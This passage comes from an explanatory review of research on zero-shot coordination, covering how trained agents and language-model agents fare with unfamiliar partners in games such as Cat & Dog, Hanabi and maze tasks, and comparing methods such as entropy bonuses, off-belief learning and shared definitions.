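The other remedy, message mutation, replaces some of the practice messages with random symbols that have not yet appeared in the game. If the teacher's symbol for an observation is replaced, the teacher has to notice and use the new symbol in the final round. To make this work, Cope and Schoots had to add training terms that reward both agents for following the code shown in practice and the teacher for using a different symbol for each observation. These terms helped with strangers only when some messages were also replaced. Replacing 30% of the messages gave a score of 0.98 with strangers. Replacing all of them gave only 0.49,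 because every practice symbol was then random and the teacher never learned to produce distinct ones.

Message mutation and channel permutation both teach agents to understand an unfamiliar code, but only message mutation teaches them to use it. Cope and Schoots tested understanding by having a scripted teacher use a random code, which students trained by either method followed almost perfectly. To test use, they had the scripted teacher run the practice rounds and a trained agent take over for the final message. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents trained with message mutation scored 0.85 at continuing the code, while those trained with channel permutation scored 0. That failure did no harm in the game, where only one agent sends messages, but it could matter in a conversation where the student has to reply in the teacher's code.

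The evidence comes from a very small game, and each result for message mutation comes from only three agents and six meetings. A lesson also takes time, because an arbitrary code for n intents needs n − 1 demonstrations, with the last meaning found by elimination. A structured code could need far fewer. In the earlier example with red and blue boxes and balls, one demonstration that 11 means "red box" would reveal the whole code, provided both agents knew that the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape.

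The method requires practice observations that both agents can see. It also changes what counts as success, because a stranger comes to understand the code during the first meeting, but not from the first message.

### Aligning messages within a team

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for related inputs and different outputs for unrelated ones. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* applies it to teams whose members see different parts of the same scene. Each message is a list of four numbers. Training pulls together messages that teammates send at about the same time and pushes apart messages from different games. For a message m and a related message h, the loss is

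−log [ exp(m · h/η) / Σₖ exp(m · k/η) ],

where k runs over all the other messages and η is a constant. The product m · h is larger when the two messages are more alike.

This works well within a team. In three games, teammates given the same observations sent messages with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.98, where 1 means that the messages point in exactly the same direction. For DIAL, an older method that passes the learning signal from one agent to another, the similarity was between 0.50 and 0.69.

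The researchers then mixed agents from separate runs of each method in two of the games. In Predator-Prey, four agents have to surround moving prey. In Find-Goal, three agents search a maze, and the score is the number of steps they take, up to a limit of 512.

| Training method | Predator-Prey score (higher is better) | Find-Goal steps (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | −17.20 | 469 |
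| Autoencoding (messages encode what the sender sees) | −37.86 | 480 |
| Positive listening (agents must react to messages) | −27.07 | 492 |
| DIAL | −22.85 | 476 |

Contrastive learning came first in both games, but its scores are still poor. Agents in Predator-Prey lose 0.01 points per step for at most 200 steps, and 0.5 for each failed capture. A team that kept away from the prey would lose 2 points, or 8 if the penalty were counted separately for each agent, which is much better than contrastive learning's −17.20. In Find-Goal, its 7-step lead over DIAL is smaller than the spread of either score. The best result in that game, 440 steps, came from mixing agents trained by autoencoding with agents trained by positive listening, although nobody had designed them to be compatible.

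The formula helps explain why alignment within a team does not carry over to other teams. The loss depends on the messages only through products such as m · h. If every agent in a team reorders its four numbers in the same way, the products and the loss do not change. There are 24 possible orders, and the contrastive loss does not favor any of them, so separate teams need not learn the same one.

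### Keeping behaviour random during training

Forkel and colleagues tried to prevent agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. They used standard reinforcement learning with a much larger bonus than usual for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. Most training programs include a small entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

The two-box game with free messages shows the effect. As before, let p and q be the probabilities that the sender and the receiver follow code X. With an entropy bonus of strength α, the agents maximise

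pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + α[H(p) + H(q)],

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Suppose both agents start at ½ and move a small distance x towards code X. Their success rate rises by 2x², and the bonus falls by about 4αx². The move is worthwhile only if α is below ½. Above that, every run stays at p = q = ½, and the agents score 50% with anyone. This closes the gap between self-play and cross-play by preventing communication, but 50% is also the highest score that strangers can reach in this game.

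Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold of this kind. Above it, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable actions alike. The proof covers an idealised form of training that stores a separate probability for every action in every situation and follows the exact direction of improvement. An earlier version also covered training with noisy steps of ordinary size. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part in an erratum because of a mistake in the proof, but they still conjecture that it is true.

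In Hanabi, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, or to 0.08 with five players, made a large difference. After training, the agents always took their most probable action.

| Players | Weak bonus, own partners | Weak bonus, strangers | Strong bonus, own partners | Strong bonus, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
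| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, which came from a method designed for zero-shot coordination. The strong bonus needs no list of symmetries and changes only one number in a standard program. Designers might not have to agree on the exact number, because agents trained with different bonuses cooperated almost perfectly when both bonuses were high and close together. But networks without memory needed much higher bonuses, so designers with different networks may need different settings. Each figure comes from only four or five runs.

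Hanabi suits this method because its hints are always literally true. A smaller game, introduced in *Off-Belief Learning*, shows what happens with other kinds of signal. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal "on" or "off" without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or quit and gain 1 point. Bob can name the pet, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or quit and gain 1 point. A private code using "on" and "off" earns 10 points between training partners but averages 0 between strangers. Showing the pet earns 7 with any partner, and agents trained with a strong enough bonus learned to do this.

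When showing the pet loses 8 points, showing it is still the best policy for strangers and earns 2. But the agents trained with a strong bonus quit for 1 point instead, because Bob's choices were so random during training that Alice could not count on a correct answer after showing the pet. A very strong bonus would cause the same problem in the two-box game with message penalties. The sender's messages would be almost random, so the receiver would do best to pick red every time, and the sender would then always use the message with the smaller penalty. They would earn 0.65 with any partner, compared with 0.85 for code X.

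In the card game Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap only with a bonus so strong that the agents could no longer learn to play well. A moderate increase can still help. Wolski and colleagues, who combined the bonus with other-play in Yokai, got better results with 0.05 than with 0.01 for every type of network they tried.

### Letting a partner see what the agent attends to

People who need to agree on one of several identical objects can look at it or point. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* presents MATE, a method that gives agents a similar signal. Each agent's network produces an attention map of how much weight the network gives to each part of the scene, and the agent's partner receives this map at the next step. Training adds a reward for attending to the objects that the partner will attend to next. It also relabels the scene at random, as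 in other-play.

In the main test, two agents have to choose the same one of five cards. They have seven steps to settle on a card, and then each chooses privately. Agents trained by ordinary self-play always matched their own partners but matched strangers no more often than chance (0.20). Agents trained with MATE scored 0.872 with their own partners and 0.823 with strangers, over 48 runs. Other-play and high-entropy training did no better than chance with strangers.

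The comparison with those two methods is not very informative, because agents in this game learn about their partners only through the attention map, and agents that don't receive one have no way to settle on the same card. Removing parts of MATE is more informative. Without the reward for attending to the same objects, agents still received each other's maps but matched cards no more often than chance. Without the random relabelling, they always matched the partners they trained with but matched strangers only at chance. Adding a channel is therefore not enough, because agents that train together can turn it into another private code.

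In a second game, two agents have to reach the same apple to collect it. MATE scored 0.446 with strangers, compared with 0.229 for ordinary training. The result is less clear in OvercookedV2, where MATE scored 132.2 with strangers, high-entropy training 125.3 (standard error 14.4) and other-play 116.8 (standard error 10.9). The order could be due to chance. The agents' views overlapped in only 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how much the maps could help.

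MATE relies on objects that both agents can see, so a high value over the third card means the same thing whichever agent produced it, unlike an arbitrary symbol. However, every designer has to expose part of the agent's internal workings in a common format, and training needs software that detects the relevant objects. A robot might do something similar by pointing or turning its camera, but the study did not test this.

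### Comparing the methods

Raw scores from different games are hard to compare because guessing is easier in some than in others. A rough alternative is to ask how much of a pair's advantage over guessing survives when a stranger replaces the training partner:

share kept = (cross-play − guessing) / (self-play − guessing).

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Guessing | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
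| Drawing digits, 1 agent per group | 0.95 | 0.229 | 0.10 | 15% |
| Drawing digits, 256 agents per group | 0.95 | 0.898 | 0.10 | 94% |
| Drawing photographs, 64 agents per group | 0.60 | 0.460 | 0.10 | 72% |
| Channel permutation | about 1 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 94% |
| MATE, card game | 0.872 | 0.823 | 0.20 | 93% |

Three different methods keep more than 90%, but in easy games with at most ten possible answers. The drawing result for photographs suggests that the share may fall when the subjects are harder to depict. Nearly all of these tests also paired agents from the same program. Wolski and colleagues found that other-play still works in one game when the implementation changes. A comparable test of the other methods would have to vary the networks that process the images in drawing, store the lesson in channel permutation, or produce the attention maps in MATE.

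The choice of method depends mainly on what future partners will have in common. A stronger entropy bonus is the easiest to try, and it makes most sense when some actions carry information without prior agreement, as hints do in Hanabi. Channel permutation suits agents that can watch the same events before they need to communicate. Training in large groups is worth the extra effort when messages can resemble what they describe. If messages are arbitrary and don't affect reward directly, and the agents have no chance to learn what they mean, none of these methods can help strangers do better than guessing, and the designers need a published codebook or a different game.

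## Testing language-model agents that have never met

Language models from rival companies have learned English from much the same text, so the message "the red box" has a meaning for both sides before they meet. Each model also works out how to play the game from a written description, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

An agent that reads the rules of a game can find a signal that trial and error usually misses. In a game that Hayler and colleagues tested, Alice can see whether Bob's lever will release a tiger or a trampoline. She can jump, which pays off only if Bob then releases a trampoline. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms usually settle on never jumping and never pulling the lever, because neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Several language models worked out from the description that a jump signals to Bob that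 the lever is safe to pull.

But a description also contains names, such as "on" and "off", that don't affect the rewards. Two models can base a code on the same names and still end up with opposite codes.

### What counts as an independent run

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent plays one role, and on each turn it reads the rules and the events so far, then names an action. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that can play every role. The program is a joint policy, so writing one corresponds to one training run.

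| Test | Code agents | Text agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Both players come from one program | Two copies of one model, with the same instructions |
| Cross-play, same model | The players come from two programs that one model wrote separately | Not defined |
| Cross-play, different models | The players come from programs by two models | Two different models |

"Self-play" is a looser term for text agents. The two copies of a model have never practised together and have no common plan, so they may not understand each other. Hayler and colleagues keep the term because a developer may have optimised the model to work with copies of itself.

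All agents were told they would be tested with independently produced partners, and were asked for policies that suit such partners. So a low cross-play score can't be due to agents expecting a partner that shared their plan.

### The Cat & Dog game

The clearest test is Cat & Dog, which Hu and colleagues introduced with off-belief learning. The variants discussed earlier had different prices. In the original, Alice shows Bob the pet by removing a barrier, and the two share these rewards:

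| Alice | Bob | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quits | – | 1 |
| Leaves the light off or turns it on | Guesses right | 10 |
| Leaves the light off or turns it on | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Leaves the light off or turns it on | Quits | 0.5 |
| Removes the barrier for 5 points | Names the animal he sees | 5 |

As in those variants, a light code earns 10 if both players share it, but it averages 0 between strangers if Bob always guesses. Removing the barrier guarantees 5.

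Now suppose Alice thinks Bob will read the light correctly with probability m. Signalling is then worth 10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10, which is more than 5 only if m is above 0.75. A convention would therefore be worth using only if more than three quarters of agents share it.

Off-belief learning finds the safe policy without being told which signals are interchangeable. The agent assumes that all past actions came from a fixed policy π₀, usually random play, and that all future actions will come from π₁, the policy it is learning. The value of its position is

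V(τᵢ) = E [ V^π₁(τ) ], with τ drawn from B₀(τᵢ).

Here τᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far. B₀(τᵢ) gives the likelihood of each full history τ if everyone had followed π₀, and V^π₁(τ) is the expected reward from then on if everyone follows π₁.

In Cat & Dog, the calculation starts with Bob. A random Alice would turn on the light equally often for a cat and a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light. Guessing is worth 0 and quitting is worth 0.5, so he quits. If the barrier is gone, he names the animal. Alice can predict both responses, so she knows that turning on the light is worth 0.5 to her, quitting 1 and removing the barrier 5. She therefore removes the barrier.

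Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs with each method. Self-play agents scored 10 in about half of the pairings and −10 in the rest, while off-belief agents scored 5 with every partner. A cognitive hierarchy did worse because its first-level agents expect their partner to act randomly in the future as well as in the past. Alice gains nothing by showing Bob the animal if he will guess at random, so she quits for 1 point.

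Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁ once the designers fix how strongly the agent favours better actions. The proof covers games in which players take turns. If both players act at once in a single round, as in the lever game, they have no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning reduces to self-play.

### Nine small games

In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues reported how language-model agents perform in Cat & Dog and eight other games. Ad-Hoc Conventions repeats a version of Cat & Dog for ten rounds, which gives the players time to establish a code. A harder version scrambles the signals before they reach Bob. In two versions of Tiny Hanabi, the first player's choice of A, B or C can reveal a card.

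Players act simultaneously in the other four games. In Narrow Tunnel, they swap places through a gap that only one can enter at a time. In Brittle Bridge, they lose 1,000 points if both stay on the bridge too long. In the Matrix Game, they try to choose a matching row and column. In Permuted Levers, they try to match levers over ten rounds, but each player sees the levers numbered differently.

The code agents ran on Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model wrote six programs per game. The table averages over the five models.

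| Game | Same program | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Brittle Bridge | −184.61 | −86.34 | −146.85 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |
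| Matrix Game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | 4.58 | 6.10 | 5.49 |

In Cat & Dog, programs written by different models scored about as badly as agents with randomly chosen codes. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, they averaged 25, although revealing the answer in every round would have earned 50. In Brittle Bridge, some programs couldn't cross even with their own partner.

In Permuted Levers, Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored 2.27 in self-play and 9.18 with other programs by the same model, whereas self-play scores are usually higher. Two players following the same rule can keep swapping levers without ever matching, and a partner with a different rule may break the cycle.

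The same-model scores come from only three separate pairs per model. In Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro's programs all used the same code and earned 10 when paired with each other, while Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.50. If each pair had an even chance of a mismatch, all three would mismatch one time in eight, so Claude's result may be bad luck. Gemini's consistency did not help its programs when they were paired with other models' programs, and they averaged −1.63 in those pairings.

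Text agents cost more to test because the model has to answer on every turn. Hayler and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each with copies of itself in all nine games and found high failure rates in seven. In Cat & Dog, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75.

### Opposite conventions that both seem natural

In one Cat & Dog game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini reasoned that neither code was inherently better, then chose "on" for "cat" because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "light on = dog" was the natural convention because a light is an active warning, and it did not consider quitting. Because they had chosen opposite codes, the pair lost 10 points.

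Hayler and colleagues then asked each text agent for the same decision 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw. The light therefore carried no information about the animal, and even a partner that knew how they behaved could only guess.

To see whether each model at least had a stable idea of what was natural, the researchers told the agents that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent convention could then have earned 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 turned the light on for both animals. It removed the barrier in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%.

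Rewording the description without changing any reward also changed what the agents did. When the signals were described as a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Translating the description into German made Qwen3-14B quit more often. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini kept sending uninformative signals throughout.

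Code agents mostly relied on order. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which makes "on" mean "cat". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gives the opposite code. Alphabetical order also fails if the partner has a German description, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The same kind of failure occurred in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint about 1s so that GPT-5.2 would play a new card, but the hint also covered an older 1 that was no longer useful. Many human players follow a convention of never hinting useless cards, and GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini did too. It played the older card, and the game ended with a score of 0.

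### Capability and reasoning effort

A more capable model isn't reliably better at coordinating with an agent it has never met. The two models that found the best policy for both roles, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, are small. As Alice they removed the barrier, and as Bob they quit when they saw only a light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has roughly a trillion parameters, did much worse than Qwen3-14B.

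Longer reasoning has mixed effects too. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat & Dog fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, and Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning made the model more likely to act as if a shared convention existed when none did. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores (1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 as effort increased) are too uncertain to show a trend.

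In newer models, more effort led to safer play. The table shows how often each one removed the barrier as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol still chose the safe action far less often than the older GPT-5.2. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) similarly found, using a word game, that the reasoning models of that time did significantly worse than older models on tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and believe.

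### Where shared meaning helps

Tiny Hanabi Fixed resembles Cat & Dog but has more helpful names. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C. B is safe and earns 8. A and C can signal the two cards, in either order, and earn 10 if the partner uses the same order. The rewards favour neither order, so agents trained with zero-shot methods earn only 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2.

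In the original Tiny Hanabi, the rewards favour reverse alphabetical order, and the only code that always earns 10 uses C for card 1 and A for card 2. The cross-play score was just 6.48. Some models followed the rewards and others followed the alphabet. GPT-5.2, for example, worked out the best code, while Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and B for card 2.

Hayler and colleagues isolated this conflict in a game where one lever gives a slightly higher reward than the rest and another has a big red arrow on it, so either could serve as a focal point. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward.

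The success in Tiny Hanabi Fixed counts as zero-shot coordination only if real partners would see the same names. Shuffling the names A and C separately for each player would remove that success. Agents that use the same website in English share its labels, but agents that use it in different languages may not.

The best results came from Hint–Guess, a game in which two players hold cards that each have a number and a letter, and both hands are public. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and has to show one of its own cards as a clue. If the target is 1B and the hinter has a 1B, it can show that card. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, the target is 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. Showing 1A would point to the wrong card, so a sensible hinter shows 3C, and the guesser infers that the target can't be 1A.

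Text agents used such clues much as people do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, paired with one another, gave the hint a person would give in every game of three scenarios and in 94% of games in the hardest scenario. They still made mistakes a human player probably wouldn't. When Grok 4.1 Fast showed 1B to indicate 1B, GPT-5.4 interpreted this as a cleverer code and guessed 1A. Code agents did poorly because they sorted the cards and matched them by position, which made the hints arbitrary again.

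### Coordination-friendly definitions

Designers of language-model agents can share a coordination-friendly definition instead of a learning rule. Hayler and colleagues wrote one under which an agent should check its plan and avoid it if it depends on a signalling convention that could be replaced by an equivalent one, or on roles that could be swapped.

With this definition, text agents removed the barrier in every recorded Cat & Dog game, across all pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2. Without it, the 12 pairings of different models averaged 2.9. Showing the agents successful play from three other games raised that average to 4.8, but some pairs still lost games. Each pairing played only five games.

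The results for the full set of games are less even. The code columns below pair different models, and the text columns pair Grok 4.1 Fast with a copy of itself.

| Game | Code, without | Code, with | Text, without | Text, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | −0.51 | 4.46 | −0.75 | 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 25.49 | 36.23 | 95.80 | 50.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled | 51.21 | 43.73 | 82.01 | 49.64 |
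| Tiny Hanabi | 6.48 | 6.55 | 7.38 | 8.22 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.53 | 7.10 | 7.80 | 7.78 |
| Brittle Bridge | −146.85 | −93.43 | −149.69 | −15.86 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −21.83 | −15.96 | −5.58 | −5.94 |
| Matrix Game | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Permuted Levers | 5.49 | 5.92 | 6.08 | 6.28 |

The definition can make agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, text agents with the definition revealed the answer in all ten rounds and earned exactly 50. Without it, Grok 4.1 Fast and its copy established a code during the game and earned almost twice as much. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the definition discouraged the alphabetical code that had worked so well. Off-belief learning would probably have the same problem, because it treats a partner's earlier signals as random and so ignores any code the agents have just established.

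Hayler and colleagues also report failure rates, and the definition lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine games. In two of the six, the Ad-Hoc games, the failure rate fell even though the average reward dropped by 32 to 46 points, because a score of 50 is just high enough not to count as a failure. In Brittle Bridge, the failure rate rose from 14% to 30% as players waited for each other to go first, but the average reward improved because the worst outcomes became rarer.

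The researchers prefer excessive caution to codes that fail badly. That is reasonable in a single round of Cat & Dog, where a wrong guess loses 10 points, but harder to defend over ten rounds, because the players learn the right answer after each round and can check whether they understand each other.

They also searched for a better text by having GPT-5.4 propose changes to the definition and keeping versions that raised cross-play scores among Grok 4.1 Fast's programs in Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting text is a single sentence, about a third as long as the hand-written definition, that begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent and brought modest gains when programs came from different models. Neither text raised scores in the small version of Hanabi.

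### Other tests with mixed pairs

Other recent studies allow more familiar choices or longer conversations, and most used older models. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions where the only aim is to give the same answer as someone else. They measured success by

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where mⱼ is the number of the n players who chose option j. This is the chance that two randomly chosen players match, so it works like an average cross-play score.

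The main comparison used Llama 3 models, Qwen 2 and 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-oss. The models did about as well as people on one set of 14 questions, but people did clearly better on a second set, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. When asked to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did about as well as people on the second set too. Extra reasoning did not help, and GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family chose the same answer more often than mixed groups did.

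In full-size Hanabi, language models don't show the collapse seen in self-play agents. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. When two different models played together, they reliably scored between what the weaker and the stronger model each scored with copies of itself. The best agents averaged about 15 out of 25. Hayler and colleagues point out that these agents relied on specialised instructions, which strangers might not share, and that teams kept their points after losing all their lives. Their scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those of trained Hanabi agents.

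Agents that can talk could first agree on a code, but they often don't. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents maps of the same maze, each with about half the cells hidden. The agents could discuss the route freely and had to agree on every move. Nearly all 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone with both maps. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as (row, column), and its copy read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same in both systems, which hid the mismatch at first.

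Speaking order affected how well mixed pairs did. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. o3 tended to open by defining a coordinate system, but when it spoke second it partly imitated its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weak agents that then finished the maze on their own. Sending such a message is like teaching a code before using it, and it requires no training.

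Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, used the same maze task to study what agents should send when messages have to be short. A proposed move doesn't show how sure the sender is. In a simple model of the problem, agents that exchange only their preferred answers keep repeating the first speaker's answer, which in one example is the wrong choice a quarter of the time. If they exchange exact probabilities instead, they can combine everything they know.

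Language models' stated probabilities often worked no better than proposed moves, because answers given a 70% probability may not be right 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues trained a correction on these probabilities and the known right answers, and it consistently improved the agents' decisions. After correction, 70% means the same thing whichever model sends it, as a colour hint in Hanabi does whichever player gives it.

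Success between models may not carry over to people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues had pairs play a communication game with pictures and words. Pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and used shorter messages over time, but mixed pairs of one person and one model did not. When the models were instructed to write more like a person, their messages shortened to human length, but the mixed pairs still shared fewer words and made more mistakes than pairs of people or pairs of models.
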